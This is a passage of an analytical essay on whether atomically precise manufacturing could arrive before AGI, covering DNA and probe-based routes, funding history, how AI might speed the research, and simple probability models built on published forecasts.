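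The Oxford printer is far from a machine that could place small molecules. If its 2.5 to 5 nanometres of play are typical thermal wobble, the wobble formula gives a stiffness of only 0.0002 to 0.0007 newtons per metre holding the sleeve. An arm that wobbled by 0.02 nanometres would need about 10 newtons per metre, roughly 15,000 to 60,000 times as much.

A better material could provide only part of that. Diamond is a few hundred times as stiff as a typical folded protein. Much of the printer's looseness comes from its joints, and Benson and colleagues suggest tighter joints, more rigid beams and a smaller canvas. These changes would be sensible, but the machine would still be made of DNA and operate in water.

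One candidate for a stiffer material is the spiroligomer, a synthetic molecule that the chemist Christian Schafmeister developed at Temple University. It is a row of linked rings that cannot rotate relative to one another, so it doesn't need to fold into a definite shape the way a protein's flexible chain does. By 2016, Schafmeister had made enough varieties to produce a wide range of shapes. The molecules weigh about 600 to 2,000 daltons, close to the size of block that a molecular printer would need.

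In 2016 Open Philanthropy heard that Schafmeister was struggling to find funding even for spiroligomer catalysts, which would have more immediate uses than machine parts. Snodin still listed spiroligomers among the most relevant lines of research in 2022. They could give Drexler's printer stiff building blocks, but nobody seems to have made a moving machine from them.

Jones agrees with Drexler that proteins and DNA are a better place to start than microscope tips, but in GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones* (2014) he doubts that they would lead to stiff factories. The machines in living cells rely on self-assembly and random motion, whereas a stiff factory would have to suppress random motion as far as possible. If the two kinds of machine work on such different principles, engineers could improve soft machines for decades without getting much closer to stiff ones.

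Drexler replies that engineers could make the change gradually, by adding mechanical conveyors to a machine that was still in water and then using less water as the conveyors took over. He advises keeping the water for as long as possible because it is hard to replace. But Open Philanthropy notes that he has not written much about this transition.

His answer is better on drying the machine out than on stiffening it. The building blocks might compensate for a soft printer's inaccuracy, because two blocks that fit together in only one way will bond at exactly the right atoms even if the printer positions them imprecisely. The product could then be more precise than the machine that made it. This already happens in DNA origami, where the pieces assemble without a machine to place them. The same method would have to work just as well with blocks that form strong bonds in every direction, and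 then with smaller and smaller blocks. Jones cannot rule that out, but nobody has yet taken the first step, which is to print a part stiffer than the printer.

### Engineered organisms are a separate danger

Drexler's route shares many tools with genetic engineering, including DNA synthesis and protein design software. According to Snodin, the difference is that synthetic biologists make gradual changes to biological machines that already work, while engineers on Drexler's route take proteins and DNA out of the cell and use them mainly as building material.

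The dangers also differ. A virus already copies itself using the cells of the people it infects, so someone who made a deadlier one would not need a molecular printer or a dry factory. That danger exists now, whether or not APM is possible. A DNA printer, by contrast, stops working when its operator stops adding strands.

Progress on shared tools could still affect the risks from both APM and biology. Snodin expects technologies on the way to advanced nanotechnology to make deadly pathogens easier to develop, but also to improve the sensors and DNA sequencers that could detect them. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which may reduce the risk of a pandemic but would do nothing to control an APM factory that runs on propane. Counting an engineered pandemic both as part of the independent risk from APM and as a risk from biology makes the case for hurrying AI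 look stronger than it is.

The boundary is less clear for Snodin's wider class of advanced nanotechnology, which could include soft, wet factories and perhaps ones based on living cells. Bacteria already multiply fast enough to qualify, but nobody can make them build a computer or an engine.

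## Why progress has been slow and what AI changes

In 1989 researchers at IBM arranged xenon atoms into letters. By 2026 microscope operators had advanced only to making chains of four carbon atoms, and DNA machines only to printing dots and linking four proteins. Drexler and Jones disagree about why progress has been so slow. Their disagreement affects the second condition, that people build APM before AGI and without its help, because AI could remove some causes of delay much more easily than others.

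### Misunderstood or simply hard

Drexler thought progress was slow because many people had the wrong idea of what APM is, research projects aimed at shorter-term goals, and hardly anyone coordinated work towards a factory (Beckstead, *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*, 2014). If this continued, he thought, APM would not arrive for a long time. If people agreed on a route and paid for a focused programme, it would be hard to rule out APM within ten years of the start. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he added that the programme would need people from many disciplines to engineer a whole system together, which is not how small laboratories that specialise in one branch of molecular science work.

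Jones thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he argues that both routes have received substantial investment, including roughly £1 billion for scanning tunnelling microscopy. Don Eigler, who spelled "IBM" with individual atoms, also attracted money, but funding fell when the work did not lead to the hoped-for advances. Jones finds it hard even to name milestones, because nobody has settled on definite aims or knows enough of the underlying science to reach them.

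Drexler and Phoenix also describe active opposition. Phoenix told GiveWell that working on APM began to limit scientists' careers in the mid-1990s. He says leaders of the National Nanotechnology Initiative and the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, opposed APM because they feared the whole field would lose its funding if people talked about APM's dangers. Drexler recalls pressure to stop the National Research Council's 2006 study, and later to make its conclusion negative. The committee recommended funding experiments, but Drexler says somebody removed the recommendation from the executive summary and few people noticed it.

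Jones does not believe that opposition held APM back, but he concedes that American science is so competitive and specialised that it discourages grand visions, and that investors seldom wait more than five years for a return. The two men therefore agree that institutions have been unhelpful, but disagree about how much faster the work would have gone with better ones.

### What the money bought

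The US government's 2015 budget included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, according to Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone warns that he is no expert on the programme's history, but his impression is that visions like Drexler's inspired it at first. After public alarm about "nano-bots" and grey goo, he says, it mainly funded separate, modest advances in chemistry and materials science, such as new kinds of nanoparticle.

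The initiative's record does not count against Drexler, because spending money on nanoparticles does not test how hard it is to build a molecular factory. But Marblestone also thinks the basic tools and knowledge for molecular manufacturing did not exist by 2003. If so, a directed programme at that time might have failed even with funding, which fits Jones's explanation better.

The £1 billion for microscopy is a more relevant test, but it is also imperfect, because most scientists who buy a scanning tunnelling microscope want to study surfaces, and few have tried to build anything with one.

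Estimates of funding for APM itself are much smaller. Phoenix put it at about $1 million a year in 2014. In 2022 Snodin guessed $10 million to $100 million a year, mostly at Zyvex and CBN. Even the top of that range is less than 7% of what the US initiative received in 2015. Snodin also guessed, very roughly, that people had come perhaps a tenth of the way to APM in 35 years. If annual funding was close to Phoenix's figure for most of that time, that was reasonable progress for the money.

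Companies have had little incentive to spend more on APM. Snodin expects few commercial uses for the first steps towards it, even if the later stages would be very valuable. A commenter on Snodin's essay, who was once involved in a related start-up, adds that the later stages have a commercial problem too, because anyone who bought an early assembler could use it to make better ones and compete with the seller. The same commenter guesses that developing APM would take less than ten years and around a billion dollars, provided the organisation was at least as competent as the Apollo programme.

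CBN is the best test of what a directed effort can do. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, was at work by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. Cowie and colleagues name Canadian Bank Note and the Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund as their sponsors. Their paper on carbon chains has 47 authors, and the work combined chemical synthesis, simulation, microscopy and custom hardware.

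CBN is close to the kind of organisation that Drexler said was missing, and it succeeded where smaller groups had been stuck. To get a tip of known structure, it combined a molecule its chemists designed, a probe its engineers etched to match, and simulations of how the two would react. A laboratory with only one of these skills would have struggled to do the same.

But CBN's progress was slow. The first report that it had mechanically removed a hydrogen atom came eight years after the purchase. In 2026, a year later, its longest deliberately built carbon chain had four atoms. Drexler would not count this as a fair trial, since he considers microscope tips the wrong route and probably had a larger programme in mind. Nobody has run a comparable programme on the route he prefers. Still, CBN's pace makes going from nothing to a working factory in ten years look very optimistic.

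Lack of direction probably explains much of why controlled reactions like CBN's took until 2025, but not why a directed team then needed years for each small step. Jones's explanation looks stronger for the large amount of work that remains.

### What AI can speed up

Drexler's and Jones's explanations lead to different expectations once AI can do research. If the main shortage is organised effort, as Drexler holds, AI could supply a great deal of it. A small company with thousands of capable AI researchers could do the work of a large programme without having to persuade sceptical chemists to join. AI could also check the calculations in *Nanosystems* one by one and might settle whether the factory is feasible, although a clear negative answer would end the project. On Drexler's view, progress should therefore accelerate sharply soon after somebody applies such AI to the problem.

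Jones thinks AI would produce many designs, most of which would fail for reasons nobody could have found without building them. Progress would speed up, but only to about the rate at which laboratories could build and test the designs.

Much of the work is suitable for AI. In 2015 Drexler listed preparations that people could make before anyone could build a factory: a design language for APM devices, quantum-chemical studies of possible reactions, a catalogue of molecular parts and detailed designs for products. All of this can be done on computers. AI has already made proteins much easier to design, and AI systems have run microscopes for hours at a time.

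| Work | What AI short of AGI can take over | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reactions | Simulating many candidates and picking the best | Testing the close calls in a laboratory |
| Designing tools and parts | Proposing molecules, proteins and DNA structures | Making and purifying them |
| Running a microscope | Finding sites, choosing settings and recognising results | Scanning, cooling, and replacing or repairing worn tips |
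| Working in parallel | Designing actuators and control circuits | Making the hardware and getting it to work |

A commenter on Snodin's essay doubts that machine learning will help much even with simulation, because the relevant structures are very different from anything in the training data. Standard methods of quantum chemistry are accurate only to within a few per cent even for easy properties, and motion is difficult to simulate for longer than a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Errors of that size matter for reactions such as CBN's carbon transfer, which depended on two bonds whose calculated strengths differed by about 1%.

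This part of the 2022 comment is dated. Researchers now train neural networks on quantum-chemical calculations, and the networks can simulate many more atoms for far longer than the calculations can. But a network trained this way generally inherits the errors in those calculations, so experiments would still have to settle close cases.

Better predictions could also save some microscope time. To remove a hydrogen atom in one example, Barrera and colleagues moved the two sides 200 picometres closer and took a picture. They repeated this, going 50 picometres deeper each time, until the atom moved at 350 picometres. This took four approaches and four pictures. A program that predicted the right depth could have saved three of each, but somebody would still have needed the last picture to see whether the reaction had worked.

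The molecular tools also need sorting because only some land upright on the surface. Others land upside down or so close together that their images overlap. Software could pick out the usable ones, but it could not make the chip cool faster or keep a metal tip from changing shape.

As AI makes the early stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking will probably become the bottleneck. This bottleneck may be especially severe in mechanosynthesis, because few laboratories have the equipment and each instrument works on one site at a time.

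A simple formula shows how much the slow part matters. Let *f* be the share of research time that goes on work AI can do, and let *k* be how many times faster AI does it. If the stages follow one another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

| Share of time AI can speed up | AI works 10 times faster | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
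| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 97% | 7.9 times | 33 times |

If Snodin's guess is right, the remaining nine-tenths of the way to atomically precise manufacturing would take 315 years at the past pace. Finishing in ten years would require progress about 32 times faster. AI alone could achieve this only if the stages it could not speed up made up no more than about 3% of those 315 years.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because good designs reduce the number of experiments as well as the time between them. Laboratories could also buy more instruments. If AI produced a convincing design for a factory, it might attract far more money than APM has ever had, and that money could speed up the experiments more than the AI did. Drexler's explanation would then apply again in another form, because progress would depend on somebody deciding to pay for a programme.

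### Whether AI-assisted APM is independent

If AI speeds up the work, it becomes harder to say whether APM is an independent danger. There are three ways people could get it:

| How people get APM | Can it precede AGI? | Effect of faster AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| With little help from AI | Yes | AGI is more likely to arrive first |
| With a lot of help from AI short of AGI | Yes | Both arrive sooner |
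| From AGI, or after AGI exists | No | APM probably arrives sooner |

Bostrom's argument depends on the danger coming from APM that people build with little help from AI. The timing of such APM would not depend on AI progress, so AI developers could reach AGI first by hurrying. CBN's work on carbon chains is fairly close to this case, since the simulations Cowie and colleagues describe are conventional quantum chemistry. But fewer laboratories are likely to work this way as AI takes over more of the design and simulation.

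APM developed with substantial help from AI short of AGI still counts as an independent risk, because it arrives before AGI and does not depend on it. But it does depend on AI progress, so speeding up AI may do nothing to prevent it. Suppose AI that can greatly speed up APM research arrives in year 3, a nanofactory in year 7 and AGI in year 9. The world then has nanofactories without AGI for two years. If every advance in AI comes one year sooner, the nanofactory arrives in year 6 and AGI in year 8, so the dangerous period still lasts two years.

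If the nanofactory had needed no help from AI, it would have arrived in year 7 either way, and speeding up AI by a year would have halved the dangerous period. If the nanofactory does depend on AI, faster AI progress shortens the period only if it brings AGI forward by more than it brings the nanofactory forward. This could happen if slow laboratory work limited how fast APM advanced while AI kept improving.

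APM that AGI designs, or that somebody builds after AGI exists, falls outside the independent risk.

The AI-assisted case also applies only to a fairly narrow range of AI. 80,000 Hours notes that automating science and technology might greatly shorten the time to APM but would itself be transformative. AI that could do three centuries of nanotechnology research in ten years could presumably do the same for many other fields. By Snodin's definition, transformative AI would then have arrived before APM.

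Snodin nevertheless sees roughly this case as the main way advanced nanotechnology could arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. The AI would have to be powerful enough to speed up the relevant sciences a lot, but not powerful enough to transform the world. That is possible, especially if AI turns out to be unusually good at chemistry, or if APM is easier than it looks and needs only modest help from AI. The range of AI capabilities that fit this case is wider if the threshold is Legg's full AGI or superintelligence, since AI could then do most of a scientist's job and still be below it.

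### Whether a secret project could surprise everyone

People would have less time to prepare if somebody built APM in secret. Phoenix thinks a government could do so in as little as ten years after starting, perhaps without any warning. Phoenix points out that the government would not have to hire leading physicists and chemists, so observers might not see them suddenly stop publishing, as they would if a new Manhattan Project had recruited them. The government could also design products in advance, so that the designs were ready as soon as a factory could make them.

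The other specialists on record about secrecy think a secret project is unlikely. Drexler called one implausible in the climate of 2014. Marblestone said that molecular manufacturing was not a known priority of any government, and that people would notice gaps in chemical shipments, budgets and researchers' time. He also thinks a secret project would be inefficient, because early science depends on lucky discoveries. For example, a central planner might never have paid for DNA origami, which later sped up the whole field. Snodin expects that informed people would probably know something was happening.

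CBN's history gives each side some support. One of its researchers wrote on Somewhereville that "lots of patent applications" took the place of journal articles for years before the experimental results came out. Anyone who followed only the journals would have missed most of the work. But patent offices normally publish applications, and by 2022 Snodin could already name the project as one of the two main recipients of well-aimed funding. The company also had little dangerous work to conceal.

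AI weakens some of these signs. A project that used AI for most of its design and simulation would need fewer chemists and physicists, so fewer of them would stop publishing. It could also finish its product designs long before it had a factory. It would still need laboratories, instruments and unusual chemicals and, on the probe route, eventually an enormous number of tips. Equipment purchases may therefore become a better sign than the movements of scientists.

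### Milestones that would count

Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought a careful observer was extremely unlikely to be surprised by atomically precise manufacturing unless there was a secret project. To track progress, Drexler would watch how stiff the structures are, how many moving parts the machines have and how fine-grained their materials are. Marblestone would look for manufacturing in three dimensions, cheaper and more varied raw materials, and larger products of the same precision. He sees no reason for anyone to work with impure raw materials yet, but would watch closely if someone tried.

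Phoenix expects a "proto-nanofactory" without an onboard computer. He says another milestone would be general agreement that APM is possible, because that would draw many more people into the field. Factories that could multiply quickly would need nanoscale computers, assembly lines and materials that are strong and conductive enough. He thinks the materials could cause the longest delay.

CBN's results make the open questions about the probe route more specific. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), asks whether researchers can reload the tools, build in three dimensions, work in parallel and repeat the results independently. So far, Blue and colleagues have moved their tools only straight up and down during a reaction. They plan to try more complicated movements and larger or different building blocks.

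| Milestone | Position in 2026 | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| A second laboratory repeats CBN's reactions | Results from one company | The method does not depend on one team |
| A tool that operators can reload | Each tool delivers one load | Long jobs need not use up a new molecule at every step |
| A solid block of added atoms | Chains of four carbon atoms | Reactions still work when the site is crowded |
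| A working moving part | None built this way | Mechanosynthesis can make machinery |
| Many devices building strongly bonded products together | Single microscope tips | Output can grow |
| A machine that makes parts for a better machine | None on either route | The technology can start to improve itself |

The last milestone would be the most alarming, because Drexler's plan depends on each generation of machines building the next, but it could come too late to be much use as a warning. Phoenix thought an early stage, with motors able to build things about a micrometre across, might last five to ten years. If AI had already designed the later machines, the time between that stage and a dangerous factory could be much shorter. Observers would do better to treat a reloadable tool or a working moving part as the warning sign.

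Some products with atomic names meet none of these milestones. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) describes a Californian company that builds tiny machines directly from computer code. The company calls its system the Matter Compiler, after a machine in a science-fiction novel, and its founder compares the system to a ribosome. But the system's smallest features are a few micrometres across, or thousands of atoms wide. The company's first product is a power switch for data centres.

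The Danish company Atlant 3D sells the Nanofabricator Pro, a machine that uses a form of atomic layer processing to make and test materials for computer chips. In this kind of process, gases react with a surface to build up very thin layers. An operator can control how thick a layer is, but not where each atom goes. The Russian news report *Будущее уже наступило?* (Dexter, 2026) incorrectly says in its headline that AI can use the machine to assemble matter one atom at a time.

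Atomic Machines shows that a hardware company can work in stealth for six years and raise $250 million. Its technology could also indirectly help the probe route if someone used it to make small, fast actuators for large arrays of microscope tips.

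## Estimating which arrives first

Nobody has yet made a moving part by mechanosynthesis, while several leading AI researchers expect AGI within a few years. APM therefore looks unlikely to arrive before AGI, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of the probability.

### Two arrival rates

Suppose that APM, for as long as it does not exist, has the same small chance *n* of arriving each year, and that AGI has the same chance *a*. In most years neither arrives. When one of them finally does, the chance that it is APM equals APM's share of the combined rate:

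chance that APM comes first = *n* ÷ (*n* + *a*)

If APM has a 0.1% chance of arriving each year (*n*) and AGI has a 5% chance (*a*), the probability that APM arrives first is 0.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 2%.

When *n* is much smaller than *a*, APM's chance of arriving first is roughly *n* times the average wait for AGI. That wait is 1 ÷ *a*, or 20 years in this example, and *n* is 0.1% a year, so the chance is about 2%. Each extra year that AGI takes adds about a tenth of a percentage point.

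AGI's arrival rate is constant in the model, so if APM arrives first, the average wait for AGI is still as long as it was at the start. At 5% a year, the world would have nanofactories without AGI for 20 years on average.

The value of *n* should already account for the possibility that APM is physically impossible. Someone who thinks APM has a 50% chance of being possible, and a 0.2% chance of arriving each year if it is, should use about 0.1%. Multiplying the result by the probability that APM is possible would count the same doubt twice.

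The formula treats the two arrivals as unrelated, although AI progress could bring APM forward and a major war could delay both. It also assumes constant rates, which is badly wrong for APM in the near term.

### Why a constant rate flatters APM

A nanofactory next year is practically out of the question, because reloadable tools, solid blocks, moving parts and large numbers of devices working together would all have to come first. The arrival rate for APM is therefore close to zero now and would rise as laboratories passed these milestones. Assuming a constant rate is unrealistic because it makes APM as likely to arrive next year as in any later year.

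Suppose APM needs six breakthroughs, one after another, and each has a 6% arrival rate once the one before it is done. The whole journey then takes 100 years on average. A single breakthrough with a rate of 1% a year also takes 100 years on average, but it is far more likely to come early:

| Time allowed | Chance of APM with one breakthrough | Chance with six in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5% | 1 in 26,000 |
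| 30 years | 26% | 1% |
| 100 years | 63% | 55% |

To beat AGI, APM now has to win six races in a row. If each breakthrough has a rate of *m*, the chance is:

[*m* ÷ (*m* + *a*)]⁶

| AGI's arrival rate | APM first, with one breakthrough | APM first, with six in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 50% | 40% |
| 5% a year | 17% | 2.6% |
| 30% a year | 3% | 0.002% |

The number of steps hardly matters if AGI is a century away, but it matters enormously if AGI is only a few years away.

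The 0.002% estimate understates the uncertainty, though, because nobody knows how many breakthroughs APM needs or how hard they are. Suppose there is a 1% chance that APM is much easier than it looks, and that all six breakthroughs together would take only ten years on average. With AGI at 30% a year, APM would arrive first about 9% of the time in this easy case. The easy case would then add about 0.09 percentage points to APM's overall chance of arriving first, about forty times as much as the hard case. Nearly all of APM's chance of beating an early AGI comes from the possibility that people are badly wrong about how hard APM is. A small constant rate is a crude way to represent that possibility.

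### Snodin's estimate

The most detailed public estimate of when APM might arrive is Snodin's, from 2022. It covers advanced nanotechnology, not just APM, and it has two parts. Snodin guessed a 1–2% chance that the technology would arrive by 2040 with no transformative AI before it. The chance that it would arrive by 2040 after transformative AI was a product of three guesses:

- a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040
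- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible
- a 40% chance that somebody develops it between the arrival of transformative AI and 2040, if both of the above hold

16% × 50% × 40% is about 3%, and adding the 1–2% gives a total of 4–5%.

Snodin describes the 1–2% estimate in two ways. The main text gives it as the probability that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 and before transformative AI (TAI). The summary gives the same figure "assuming that advanced nanotechnology comes before TAI", which sounds like a probability conditional on TAI coming later.

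The footnotes support the first reading. According to one, the figure does not assume feasibility. Another compares it with a guess of 1% by Daniel Eth, a former colleague of Snodin's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eth's guess was roughly for advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040 without advanced AI arriving first. The addition also works only on the first reading, because a conditional probability would have to be multiplied by the chance that AI is late before being added to the 3%.

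In 2022, Snodin thought there was an 84% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2040, so the choice made little difference. It matters a lot to anyone who now puts that chance at 10%.

Snodin also gave a median date of about 2110 for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, that median would imply about 0.8% a year and 13% by 2040, or 6–7% after allowing for a 50% chance that the technology is feasible. Snodin's estimate without transformative AI is only 1–2%, so Snodin too expects the annual chance to be low at first and higher later.

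The commenter on the essay who doubted Drexler's friction figures thought even 1–2% was astonishingly high and put the chance below one in 10,000. No research programme active in 2022 seemed on course for advanced nanotechnology by 2040. The commenter thought even a huge project was unlikely to succeed, because it would have to invent the synthesis methods, molecules, assemblies, power supply and control systems within about three generations of graduate students.

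Snodin agreed that the world was not on track, but thought it was very hard to be 99.99% sure of anything like this. If the technology did arrive that fast, forecasters would probably have made some wrong assumption without noticing. The commenter replied that this reasoning could lead someone to give nearly the same probability to a series of increasingly demanding scenarios, but did give a weaker technology about a 1% chance of arriving by 2040. This was machinery perhaps a hundred times as productive as living things but limited mostly to biological kinds of product.

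The reply is good, because consequential APM has to be cheap, fast and versatile at once. But the commenter also expected machine learning to help very little, which is harder to believe now than in 2022. Eth said his own 1% might move by up to a factor of ten, and Snodin's figure seems uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction.

### What AI forecasters expect now

Snodin's 16% for transformative AI by 2040 looks very low today. Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028 in the interview The Decoder reported. In November 2026 he raised the figure to 65% before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis, Legg's DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects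 AGI Within Three Years*).

Some forecasts are for a higher threshold. In Patel (2026), Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, assuming nobody slows AI development down.

Two other AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, disagree about the pace of AI progress in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, compared with Kokotajlo's estimate of above 50%.

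Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and AI experts also underestimated the pace. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

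Todd's comparison covers only a short period, and it tests forecasts of AI capabilities rather than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Even so, it gives some reason to take the short timelines seriously.

### Snodin's estimate with 2026 numbers

If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is now 90%, the part of Snodin's estimate in which AI comes first rises to 90% × 50% × 40% = 18%.

Snodin's 40% can stay, although it was a guess to begin with. If AI arrives earlier, it has more time to develop nanotechnology before 2040, but four years have also passed since the forecast. At a constant rate, a 16% chance starting in 2022 and a 90% chance starting in late 2026 both mean that AI, if it arrives by 2040, has an average of about nine years left before then.

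The independent part shrinks because nanotechnology has fewer years in which to arrive first. If transformative AI has a 16% chance of arriving by 2040, an average of about 16.5 of the 18 years from 2022 would pass before it arrived. Snodin's 1–2% spread over those years is 0.06–0.12% a year. If the chance is 90%, only about five of the 13 years left before 2040 would pass before transformative AI arrived. At the same yearly rate, nanotechnology would have a 0.3–0.6% chance of arriving first.

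| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Nanotechnology by 2040, after AI | Nanotechnology by 2040, before AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (Snodin, 2022) | 3% | 1–2% | 4–5% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.6–1.1% | about 11% |
| 90% | 18% | 0.3–0.6% | 18–19% |

The 50% row is close to Erdil's view if the threshold is full automation. Anyone who expects transformative AI sooner than Snodin did should therefore think advanced nanotechnology is more likely to arrive by 2040, but much less likely to arrive first.

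Even the 0.3–0.6% estimate may be too high for APM developed without AI, because Snodin's main scenario relied on AI to speed up the research.

### The race with current forecasts

The same calculation supports 0.1% a year as a reasonable value of *n* for the near future, towards the top of the range that Snodin's figures imply. Turning Legg's forecast into a rate takes one more step. Legg gives minimal AGI a 35% chance of not arriving in the roughly 1.1 years from late November 2026 to the start of 2028, so:

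*a* = −ln(0.35) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.95 a year

An AGI arrival rate of 0.95 per year means about a 61% chance of arrival within one year, not 95%, because the rate applies only while AGI has not yet arrived. The formula then gives 0.001 ÷ 0.951, so APM arrives first about 0.1% of the time.

The next table applies the same method to the other forecasts. It treats Hassabis's two to three years as a median of two and a half. The last column uses *n* = 1% a year, which might be appropriate if AI short of AGI made APM research ten times as productive.

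| Forecast | AGI's arrival rate | APM first if *n* = 0.1% | APM first if *n* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: minimal AGI, 65% before 2028 | 95% a year | 0.1% | 1% |
| Christiano: superintelligence, one in three within a year | 41% a year | 0.2% | 2% |
| Hassabis: AGI in two to three years | 28% a year | 0.4% | 3% |
| Erdil: full automation, median 2040 | 5% a year | 2% | 17% |
| A reader who gives AGI even odds by the mid-2090s | 1% a year | 9% | 50% |

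Tripling Hassabis's forecast, the worst case in Todd's rule for company leaders, would put the median arrival of AGI seven and a half years away and give APM about a 1% chance of arriving first.

These rows use different thresholds, and Legg's, minimal AGI, is the lowest. It is lower than transformative AI because a system could do most people's cognitive work and still need years to transform the world. Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI would make the average wait for full AGI about four to seven years. APM would then have about a 0.4–0.7% chance of arriving before full AGI, several times its chance of arriving before minimal AGI.

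The last row needs a different correction. If AGI takes most of a century, laboratories will have time to pass many of the milestones, so APM's rate should not stay at 0.1% a year. Snodin's median implies a long-run rate close to 1% a year, but it assumes that APM is feasible. With even odds of feasibility, the 50% in the table falls to 25%. Snodin's median also allows for help from transformative AI, so it is probably too early for APM without such help. A reader who expects AGI near the end of the century might therefore give APM a 9% to 25% chance of arriving first.

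The commenter's estimate of a one in 10,000 chance by 2040 implies a much smaller *n*, about 0.0006% a year. If that estimate is right, APM would have only about a one in 9,000 chance of arriving first, even with Erdil's late date for full automation.

### Other estimates of when APM might arrive

The shortest timelines assume substantial investment and agreement on how to build APM. Under those conditions, two of the five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed, Drexler and Phoenix, thought that APM advanced enough to be dangerous or to change society might be possible within a decade. The other three, Moriarty, Jones and Marblestone, thought it was further away. The five may not have had the same capabilities in mind, and Open Philanthropy was unsure how much they really disagreed.

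Neither of Drexler and Phoenix's conditions has held since, so their decade has not started.

Drexler's earlier forecast was less conditional. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) describes the prediction in *Engines of Creation* as assemblers within thirty years, which would have been by 2016. The book's outer limit is 2036, but meeting it would take far faster progress than either route has shown.

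Robin Hanson, an economist who admires *Nanosystems* and thinks physical law allows full nanotechnology, extrapolated from past progress instead. In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), he guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At that pace the whole process would take 90 to 270 years, so 63 to 243 years would have remained, slightly less than Hanson's estimate.

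Hanson's main complaint was that Drexler argued carefully for what the technology could do but gave little reason to expect it to arrive suddenly. Hanson argued that modern jets can circle the world quickly, but this never meant that the first country with any industry could take over the world. Drexler replied that past work labelled "nanotechnology" was a poor guide to APM. He considered progress fast because the largest three-dimensional structures built with atomic precision had grown from hundreds of atoms to many millions.

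Both men had a point, because "10% of the way" depends on how you measure progress. The largest DNA structure from Arizona State University has around 200 million atoms, while a kilogram of carbon has 5 × 10²⁵. That is essentially no progress by number of atoms, but about a quarter of the way on a logarithmic scale starting from a few hundred atoms in 1986. At the same exponential rate, the rest would take another 120 years. Neither measure accounts for the hard part, which is placing the pieces instead of letting them assemble themselves.

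A commenter on Hanson's post thought the long estimate was about right if humans did the work, but that it would be quite reasonable to expect a sharp acceleration if machine intelligence played a large role. Help from AI is also the main reason Snodin's median is 2110, when the past pace of progress would suggest a date about three centuries away.

Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are scarce and weak. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has markets based on Snodin's definitions:

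- **Core APM before 2030.** *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* stood at 14% in November 2025. By Snodin's definition ribosomes are already core APM, so the traders must have had something artificial in mind.
- **Complex APM before 2040.** Manifold's *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 41% in May 2026, with 13 traders.
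- **Consequential APM before 2040.** *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 45% in April 2025, with 19 traders.

Every consequential system is also complex, so the last figure should not be higher than the one before it. The year between the two prices may explain the difference, but with so few traders, a single bet could too. The 45% is far above Snodin's 5–25% estimate of the chance that consequential APM is feasible at all.

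The questions do not appear to exclude APM that AI develops, so even an accurate market price would be little help in estimating whether APM or AGI comes first. Their standard of precision is also fairly loose. A related market, *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, uses Snodin's limits on cost and speed but requires only 99.9% of the atomic structure to match the design, which is far less demanding than Drexler's error rates.

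A more confident forecast from China concerns a different technology. *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮* (高, 2026) reports that Song Fengqi, a physicist at Nanjing University, said at an event in August 2026 that "atomic-level manufacturing" might see a wave of industrial growth within ten years. Song's examples include films a single atom thick, beams of atomic clusters that machine computer chips without damaging them, and equipment that makes a thousand or more new kinds of molecule in five minutes. These could all succeed commercially without bringing anyone much closer to a factory that builds large objects by placing molecules.

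The other estimates are also not fully independent of Snodin's. 80,000 Hours says it is really hard to know when APM will arrive, then quotes Snodin's 4–5%. Eth had worked with Snodin, and the Manifold question about core APM includes Snodin's 1–2% for traders to see. Much of the public discussion since 2022 relies on Snodin's numbers, which Snodin called "very made up and not stable".

### Estimates of the danger

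Some people have skipped the question of arrival and estimated the chance of a disaster directly. The best-known figures come from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guesses about various disasters before 2100 and published the medians:

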